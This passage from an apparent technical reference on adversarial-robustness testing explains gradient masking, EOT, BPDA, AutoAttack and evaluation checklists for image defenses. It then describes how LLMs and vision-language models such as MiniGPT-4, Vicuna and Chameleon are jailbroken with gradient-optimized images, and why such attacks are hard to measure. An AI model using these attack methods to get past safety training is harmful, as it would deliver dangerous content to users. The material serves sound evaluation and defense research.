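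The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), doesn't require computing every pattern. If $t$ is a random transformation from the defense's distribution $T$, the attacker follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

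At every step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations and averages their gradients. Effects specific to one pattern tend to cancel, while changes that help against most patterns add up. Drawing new patterns also avoids the overfitting that Athalye and colleagues attribute to the 21-pattern attack, which used a fixed set. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under Xie and colleagues' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues got this result even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

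EOT fails if every individual gradient is zero. Suppose the one-pixel defense adds random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 before rounding. At $x = 0.52$, the result is 0.5 four times in five and 0.6 otherwise, so the average is exactly 0.52. This average rises with $x$ at a slope of 1, but each run still has a slope of zero, so the average of those slopes is also zero. The equation above does not hold here because rounding makes the output jump. This is why attacking a defense that is both random and non-differentiable requires BPDA as well as EOT.

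Attackers can easily get this wrong too, as happened with stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off parts of the network at random. Athalye and colleagues had reported cutting its accuracy to 0% with EOT. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by the defense's lead designer and one of its attackers, corrected that result. The defense averages its answers over many random runs, but Carlini's copy left out the averaging, and to keep normal accuracy he had to make the pruning much weaker than the designers prescribed. Against a correct copy, the EOT attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps, and accuracy stayed where the designers had claimed.

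Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking and found that adversarial images made for the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, more often than images made by attacking the defense directly. So they used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass and removing it on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This confirmed the 2018 verdict, though the evidence originally given for it was wrong and went uncorrected for two years. They also caution that BPDA often weakens an attack unless applied carefully.

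Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. A random classifier sometimes mislabels an image by chance, so a tester who counts one wrong answer as a success overstates the attack's effect. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that testers should judge the classifier's average prediction instead. Evaluations typically averaged about 10 to 30 random samples, but the defense in that paper needed about 150 for a stable average.

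### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense may have a perfectly good derivative that is hopeless to compute. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an image $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ whose image comes closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search takes $L$ steps of gradient descent, usually 200:

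$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\, \nabla_z \|G(z_k) - x\|_2^2$$

To compute the gradient with respect to $x$, an attacker must backpropagate through all 200 steps, and the chain rule multiplies together one factor per step. If every factor were 0.9, the signal would shrink to about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ of its original size, and if every factor were 1.1, it would grow almost 200 million times.

Samangouei and colleagues concluded that a longer search made the defense more robust, because one digit classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM with 200 search steps but only 94.7% with 25. Results in their own appendix suggest another reason. With no attack, going from 25 steps to 200 raised a different classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 98.6%, because a longer search reproduces the digit better. Better reproduction probably explains much of the gain under attack too.

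Reparameterization avoids the search altogether. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defense would leave alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\text{for all } z$$

The defended classifier $f(g(h(z)))$ then equals $f(h(z))$, and the gradient passes through $h$ only once. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of $h$ is the generator itself, since an image that $G$ produced is already its own closest match. Athalye and colleagues minimized

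$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where the first term keeps the result close to the real image, $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and $c$ sets the balance. They found an adversarial image every time. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended network.

This attack failed because the search in the real software is imperfect, and the attack that left 55% accuracy used BPDA instead. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) made the first attack work in a revision dated July 2019. It searched over $z$ as before, but added random noise to the generated image and averaged over it, as in EOT. In effect, this looks for an image whose surroundings are also misclassified, so a small shift doesn't restore the correct label. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same budget, and to 5% with the settings Samangouei and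 colleagues had recommended. Defense-GAN therefore no longer counts as partly robust.

An attacker who can't find a suitable $h$ may still be able to use BPDA. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) also used a long computation to move images toward more typical ones, and they dismissed attacks through the whole system partly because of vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip that computation on the backward pass. Newer defenses that clean images with diffusion models also involve long computations that are hard to differentiate through.

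### Five warning signs

An attacker must suspect masking before trying any of these remedies. Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of test result that should raise that suspicion.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. In Xie and colleagues' test with 21 patterns, the largest FGSM attack left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy, while the Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the attacks did not have equal budgets.
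2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so extra knowledge should never hurt. The published tables for Defense-GAN already contained this sign. FGSM computed on substitute networks left one digit classifier with 93.1% or 91.4% accuracy, depending on the substitute. The same attack with full access left 98.8%.
3. An attack with no budget limit fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so any failure is the fault of the search. With no limit, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable Defense-GAN classifier only 30% of the time, and the strongest less than 5%.
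4. Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss. Random sampling uses no information about which direction is promising. If 100,000 random tries succeed where PGD fails, the gradient is probably misleading.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. As in the tests on MiniGPT-4, this suggests that the search is missing images that the larger budget allows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found a case in which the success of a strong PGD variant did not rise steadily with the budget.

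The one-pixel defense shows four of the five signs of gradient masking. PGD starting from 0.52 stays there whatever the budget, so raising the budget doesn't help and even an unbounded attack fails. A fifth of the permitted range is adversarial, so random sampling soon succeeds where PGD fails, as does black-box SPSA with wide probes. The only missing sign is one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, because both fail equally.

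### A defense that passed all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case of masking. Many researchers nevertheless began to use them as a checklist, treating a defense that showed none of them as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and examines one of those defenses as a counterexample.

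The defense, from *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018), adds random noise inside the network during both training and use. Each value $v$, such as a weight, becomes

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise scaled to the spread of the values, and the network learns the strength $\alpha$ during adversarial training. The designers worked through the checklist on CIFAR-10. PGD beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and larger budgets helped until accuracy reached zero. They did not run the random-sampling test, arguing that it mattered only if gradient attacks found nothing. They also gave PGD up to 100 steps and found that the defense still beat ordinary adversarial training.

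In the designers' own tests, a small network kept 45.9% accuracy under PGD with the noise on, compared with 39.1% for ordinary adversarial training. With the noise off at test time, its accuracy fell to 31.5%. Apparently, the training had produced weaker weights and the noise hid this. The designers noticed the drop and considered whether the noise was merely weakening the attack, but they decided that it wasn't. The pattern was less clear in larger networks, and the deepest one slightly outperformed ordinary adversarial training even with the noise off.

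Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. The figures below are for a budget of 4/255.

| Network, all with adversarial training | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 50.9% | Not needed |
| Noise in weights, one strength per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
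| Noise in weights, one strength per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Noise in weights, one strength per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise in layer outputs, one strength per layer | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Noise in layer outputs, one strength per channel | 55.9% | 43.3% |

Noise appeared to add between 4 and 12 points of accuracy, but under EOT every noisy network did worse than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred at a budget of 2/255, and also in a different type of network, a transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

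The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues did not rerun the checklist on their own networks. The defense passed the checklist on CIFAR-10 but failed under attack on ImageNet. The checklist's random-sampling item was also never tested. Still, the designers had offered the checklist as evidence that masking did not cause the improvement, and on ImageNet the improvement disappeared when the attacker averaged the gradients.

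The defense probably passed because it masked its gradients only partly. The signs of masking appear when gradient attacks become so weak that a cruder method beats them. Here the noise weakened PGD by 12 to 18 points, but PGD was still stronger than FGSM. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also treats masking as a matter of degree and calls for a way to measure it.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they warn that even this may miss some cases. *Keep It Real* (2025) offers another check, which is to replace a defense's gradient with random noise. In a test of defenses based on image compression, doing this to one defense made little difference to the attack's results, so the original gradient had apparently given the attacker almost no useful information.

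Some researchers still treat the absence of a sign of gradient masking as proof that a model doesn't mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds SPSA weaker than PGD on most of its models and concludes that those models don't mask gradients. The comparison has some value, since it exposed masking in one type of model. But SPSA may have been weaker because it averaged only 16 or 32 random directions and used a probe width of at most 0.001, which would return a slope of zero on the one-pixel defense.

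*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, makes a similar argument about transfer. It reports that attacks made on other models had little effect while white-box attacks did a lot of damage, and considers this inconsistent with masking. But transfer can fail simply because two models differ, and Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to transferred images even though its true robust accuracy was 0%. The study's finding that longer attacks kept changing the result is better evidence that the gradients carry some information. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agent systems.

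## What rules for testing defenses came out of the failures?

### The 2019 checklist

Researchers who had designed defenses and researchers who had broken them wrote testing rules together. In 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues, including Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini had broken, published the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They sorted common mistakes into severe flaws that can invalidate a result, pitfalls that affect many evaluations, and special cases. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy them all.

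The main rule is that designers should finish the defense and then try as hard as they can to break it. Athalye and colleagues compared this attempt to a model's final evaluation on test data. Designers who change the defense afterwards need a new attack, because they aimed the old one at a different design. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear and asked others to stop citing the study to support such tests.

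Several items help testers notice that an attack has failed for technical reasons:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, but in some cases attackers have needed a million.
- Fix the random choices in a random defense. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty.
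- Remove the protective parts of the defense and attack what remains. If that still looks robust, some other component is probably interfering with the attack.
- Try any new attack on a model that is weak by design.

Carlini and colleagues also wanted testers to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 50 of 100 images. If they succeed on the same 50, accuracy is 50%, but if they succeed on different ones, it is zero. A table that lists the attacks separately shows 50% in both cases.

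The guide also asks designers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses from the 2018 conference as testing their security.

### Why adaptive attacks still failed

In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen defenses with existing techniques, even though nearly all the designers had tested their own defenses with attacks they called adaptive. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues warned, in an informal "no free lunch" rule, that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

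Some of the designers' attacks pursued the wrong objective. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training has a detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. An attack that raises them to 9 and 7 has raised the wrong class's score by 6 without changing the label. Even a perfect search could fail with this objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

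Other attacks used to test defenses were too complicated. One defense, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if making the image adversarial would take too many steps. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, which are hard to optimize together. Their version of PGD also used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When the classifier was confident, that gradient was often 0.00001 or smaller, so each step barely changed the image. Tramèr and colleagues used a simple search instead. They made an image that the classifier confidently mislabeled, then looked along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

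### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noted that some designers had tried to follow the 2019 guide and still misjudged how robust their defenses were. They attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for each defense, so their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget to explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it restarts from the best image so far.

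Croce and Hein also replaced the usual loss, cross-entropy, in one of these attacks. Cross-entropy gradients vanish when a network's logits are very large, as they did with defensive distillation. The replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one gap between logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the right class, $z_w$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the right class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, but it raises the right class's probability from 98% to almost exactly 100% and reduces the cross-entropy gradient to effectively zero. The DLR loss becomes positive once a wrong class has a larger logit than the right one.

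The full procedure for each image is:

1. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 100 steps.
2. Run Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. Run FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, against the same number of wrong classes.
4. Run Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.
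5. Count the image as broken if any of the four attacks fooled the classifier within the budget.

For random defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, as in EOT. They also dropped FAB, because its images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness makes them fail.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tested AutoAttack on 49 networks without randomness and found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. The designers of the exception had run PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

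The four attacks complement each other, as three CIFAR-10 networks show. The figures are accuracy under attack, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
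| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. It can't be more than that, as the bottom row shows. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the loss of k-winners-take-all jumped around too much for ordinary gradients, so they averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and cut the defense's accuracy almost to zero. They also pointed out that AutoAttack can't run directly on many defenses, such as those that detect and reject images.

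However, attacks designed by hand are not always stronger. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 26.3%, while the attack Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced it only to 32%, though the two teams may have tested slightly different versions of the defense.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack and released a collection of robust models that anyone can download. It tests every entry with the same attacks under the same budget. It also restricts which models may enter, to exclude defenses that make gradient attacks fail without making the model more robust.

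Designers can overfit their defenses to a fixed test, so the RobustBench project page also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on entries where AutoAttack warns that the score may be too high. The organizers want the leaderboard to show the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it.

RobustBench also marks a result as suspect when Square Attack does better than the attacks that use gradients, which is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. This rule would flag the k-winners-take-all result above. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) object in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the rule won't catch every flawed test, because black-box attacks take a lot of computation and often fail too.

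### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues instead looked for signs of trouble in the attack's own search. They defined six indicators, each linked to a fix.

| Problem | What triggers the indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | EOT |
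| Discarded success | An image found during the search fools the model, but the final one does not | Return the best image |
| Stopping too early | The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Ignoring part of the defense | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | A loss that covers the whole defense |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

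A tester checks the gradients on a few images before running the full attack, then uses the other indicators of failure to fix the attack and run it again. Pintor and colleagues found a programming error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so some successful attacks were discarded.

The indicators helped repair attacks on several defenses that researchers had already broken. In a test on 100 images, k-winners-take-all kept 67% accuracy under its designers' attack but 9% after that attack was repaired. The two versions of Auto-PGD left it with 35% and 28%. Against one of the detectors in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", Auto-PGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy but 68% with the DLR loss, so a tester who had run only the DLR version would have badly overrated the detector.

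Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer models, five of them from RobustBench, and called all six evaluations unreliable because the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation size. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they checked only ten images per model and left out FAB and Square Attack. The failures show that the search can get stuck, but not that the models' accuracy at 8/255 is much lower than reported. An evaluation that triggers none of the indicators may also still be unreliable. Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

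### Planting a weakness

When an attack fails, a tester would like to know whether it would have found an adversarial image if there had been one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, answer this by creating a version of the defense that certainly has one. The test works as follows:

1. Take an image and make many slightly altered copies well inside the budget, plus one or more copies at its edge.
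2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the modified network, starting from the original image. Each edge copy is now an adversarial image within the budget, so a competent attack should find one.
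5. Try random changes too, about as many as the attack had steps, to see how hard the task is.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. An attack that fails this test can't be used as evidence that the defense is strong, but its failure doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

In the one-pixel defense that rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, the original pixel is 0.52 and the budget is 0.05. Inner copies between 0.51 and 0.53 all round to 0.5, and the planted copy at the edge, 0.57, rounds to 0.6, so a new last layer can tell them apart. PGD starting from 0.52 still gets a gradient of zero, never moves and fails the test. PGD with BPDA reaches the planted copy and passes. Ten random tries would succeed about 89% of the time, because a fifth of the permitted range rounds to 0.6, so an attack that fails this test is a very poor guide to robustness.

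Detectors need an extra test, because an attack could pass the basic one while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues also plant images that the detector rejects and check whether the attack can find them. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

The method flagged eleven of thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations were all too optimistic. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven. For one of the two, the designers' attack found the planted images only 4% of the time because a coding error let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the error fixed and more PGD steps, the attack found every planted image, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and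 the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The method missed two flawed evaluations. For the first, the planted task was too easy, and random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. The second was the evaluation of EMPIR, the vote among low-precision networks. Its attack worked but was set to move each image away from the network's own guess instead of the true label. When that guess was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted task couldn't reveal this because the modified network's initial guess is always right.

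Testers also have to choose how hard to make the task. If it is too hard, even a good attack may fail. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken defenses fell short of the pass mark, though this may mean better attacks exist. The standard version of the test also assumes an ordinary last layer, so designers of unusual systems have to write their own version.

### Did the rules help?

Tramèr and colleagues credit the community's guidelines with a clear improvement in testing, while Pintor and colleagues say researchers mostly neglected them. As evidence, Pintor and colleagues cite the thirteen defenses broken in 2020, which they describe as published after the guidelines. But at least one, the defense based on the Fourier transform, dates from 2018. The two views can be reconciled, because many designers started running adaptive attacks but ran them badly.

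Standard attacks brought a more definite benefit by making results comparable. One defense from 2020 had a reported accuracy under attack of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, far above the 47.0% reported for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the newer defense scored 36.5% and the older one 44.0%, so anyone comparing the published figures would have picked the weaker defense.

Automation also matters because few people re-test defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. AutoAttack lets designers and reviewers catch many failures without waiting for an expert. But it runs the same procedure on every defense, so by the "no free lunch" rule, some weak defenses will pass. A poor AutoAttack score is strong evidence against a defense, but a defense that scores well still needs to be tested with an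 adaptive attack.

### The six checks

The following six checks are this reference's own summary of the rules from image defenses.

1. Did the attacker know the defense? The attack should target the complete system, including any filter or detector. Designers may keep a secret only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Adding the same random numbers to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could find them by subtraction.
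2. Did the testers run several strong attacks until they stopped improving? The attacks should differ in kind, since two versions of PGD tend to fail together. A model trained on one attack needs testing with others.
3. Did they test for gradient masking? The warning signs are a start, but Popovic and colleagues showed that a defense can avoid them and still mask its gradients. A planted weakness gives more direct evidence that the attack works.
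4. Did they state the threat model and keep to it? It should limit what the attacker can know and change, but not which methods the attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.
5. Did they measure the cost to harmless use? A classifier needs a figure for accuracy without an attack, and a detector needs one for false alarms. If attacks are rare and mistakes cheap, even a small loss may be too much. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench lists no undefended models for comparison, and finds that robust models still give up a substantial amount of ordinary accuracy.
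6. Did they judge success independently of the defense? An image classifier's answers can be compared with the true labels, and EMPIR's evaluation went wrong because it used the network's own guesses instead. Random defenses also need a baseline without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that one classifier built on generative models mislabeled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when they simply submitted them again.

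## What changes when the target is a model that writes text?

The rules for testing image defenses grew out of work on classifiers, where a tester can compare the answer with a known label, hold the attacker to a perturbation budget and follow the gradient toward an error. All of this is harder when the target is a large language model (LLM), the part of a VLM that writes the reply. Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that attacks and defenses for these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problem, which researchers still haven't solved after a decade.

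### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Some harmful replies shouldn't count as successful jailbreaks. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

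The attacker's powers are also hard to limit. A jailbreak has no natural perturbation budget, and an attacker who has the model's weights can retrain the model or delete parts of it. This can make a language model release information that its developers meant to hold back, whereas it would be pointless against a classifier, since anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by retraining it badly. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes was artificial, but it let researchers compare defenses. Without a shared limit, two jailbreak studies that both allow "any input" may test very different attackers.

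PGD works by raising or lowering a number, but there is no formula for harm. Attackers therefore optimize a stand-in, often the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, even though the rest of the reply may be harmless. Searching for the right words is also difficult. Rando and colleagues describe the search as close to random, and report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Automated methods were better than people at attacking image classifiers.

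Language models also lack a shared minimum test like AutoAttack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a candidate, a language model that uses a judge's scores to learn how to attack other models and needs only black-box access to them.

Adversarial training and certificates both depend on a budget. Without one, developers train on known attacks, add filters or randomly alter inputs, and nobody can calculate how much protection these measures provide.

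Evaluation is harder partly because automated judges make mistakes, and a defense may make the same ones. Suppose 100 attacks produce 40 harmful replies, and the judge flags 30 of them. A developer adds an output filter that works much like the judge and blocks those 30. The measured attack success rate falls from 30% to zero, but the true rate falls only from 40% to 10%. Rando and colleagues warn that such a filter can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

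It is also hard to measure how much a defense interferes with harmless use. This matters because a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe. A classifier can be tested on its one task, but people use a language model for almost anything. Companies also change their hosted models without announcing it, so when an attack stops working, an outside researcher can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one attack.

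In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) similarly blame much of the last decade's slow progress on badly chosen research goals, including a focus on improving scores without rigorous, standardized tests.

### Is this too pessimistic?

Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that the work looks harder because researchers have finally taken on the real problem. Researchers knew that pixel budgets were a simplification. They could have set similar limits for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose to study attackers without limits.

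This reply accepts that the problem is harder and defends the choice to work on it. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think it is worth showing that a deployed system can cause harm, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. But for scientific understanding they prefer narrow, formal problems, and they see little hope for the broad problem if researchers can't make progress on the narrow ones. Image jailbreaks already offer one such narrow problem, in which the attacker can alter a given photograph within a pixel budget and must get the model to give one of a fixed list of replies.

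Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. The reply is therefore most convincing for narrow prohibitions, such as never printing a particular password, and weaker for dangerous knowledge that overlaps with ordinary chemistry or computing, where the model must still answer legitimate questions.

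Developers can also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. A model can refuse far more of the common jailbreaks and still fail against an attacker who keeps looking for new ones. Weak tests may also exaggerate the progress. A lower average success rate is a real gain when attackers are after insults, but a single success could be enough to cause serious harm when they want help with a weapon. Rando and colleagues also discuss layered and secret safeguards, which protect users in practice but make rigorous outside testing harder.

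### What images keep from the old setting

Pixels are continuous, so a tester who has the weights of a vision-language model can still use gradient search. The stand-in objective is still imperfect, but gradient search is much better at finding an image that achieves it than at finding text that does.

Qi and colleagues calculated that an image for MiniGPT-4 can take about $10^{362507}$ values, while the 32 words that would fit in its place, from a vocabulary of 10,000, allow only $10^{128}$ combinations. A larger search space helps an attacker only if there is a good way to search it, which gradients provide. On requests about violence and crime, their text attack even lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of harmful replies, from 50.1% to 24.0%.

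Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees the advantage of image attacks over text attacks, and that better text search might reduce it. Text search has since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote text-attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that failed text attacks had proved little, because image attacks succeeded easily. One of their text results already suggested that safety training was not the only reason Vicuna resisted. They ran the same two text attacks on a chat model without safety training. The better attack succeeded 61% of the time when the attacker's words came after the user's question, but only 2% of the time when they came before it. Safety training can't explain that failure, so the attack must have been weak.

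Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on GPT-2 with problems that followed the same logic as the planted weaknesses of Zimmermann and colleagues. A language model almost always continues some phrases the same way, such as writing "Obama" after "Barack". Carlini and colleagues tried up to a million short contexts until they found one that made the model write something else. The text attacks then had to find any context with the same effect, and they failed on most of the problems.

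The image attack never failed. It worked on VLMs built around Vicuna, so some inputs did make Vicuna write abusive text, although the text attacks had failed to show this.

This did not prove that a text jailbreak existed, because the numbers an image produces need not match those of any real words, so Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that stronger text attacks would work. A VLM's resistance to text attacks is poor evidence about its resistance to image attacks.

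Some newer VLMs instead turn an image into tokens from a fixed list, as they do with text, and that step has no useful gradient. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the step with a smooth approximation, much as BPDA does for image defenses. On Chameleon, a family of such models from Meta, the resulting images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They also did better than text optimized for the same objective, with a third of the computation. If plain PGD fails on one of these models, a tester could easily mistake the missing gradient for robustness.

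### The advantage depends on having the weights

Image jailbreaks rarely work on models other than those they were optimized on. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always jailbroke the models they attacked, usually within 500 optimization steps, but had little or no effect on others. Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but not on any other model.

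The images transferred better only between nearly identical models. On three models that were identical to the attacked one except for some extra training data, the images raised the score for harmful and useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Qi and colleagues had also found weak transfer. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from another VLM, LLaVA, from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image made for LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%.

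This is surprising, since adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain it by separating changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation of that input. Suppose a network computes an internal representation $\phi(x)$ and then a score:

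$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Another network can give the same score for every input while storing its representation differently, for example rotated by a matrix $Q$. Any change to $x$ then has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For the best attack on the first network and a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the second effect, relative to the first, is about

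$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

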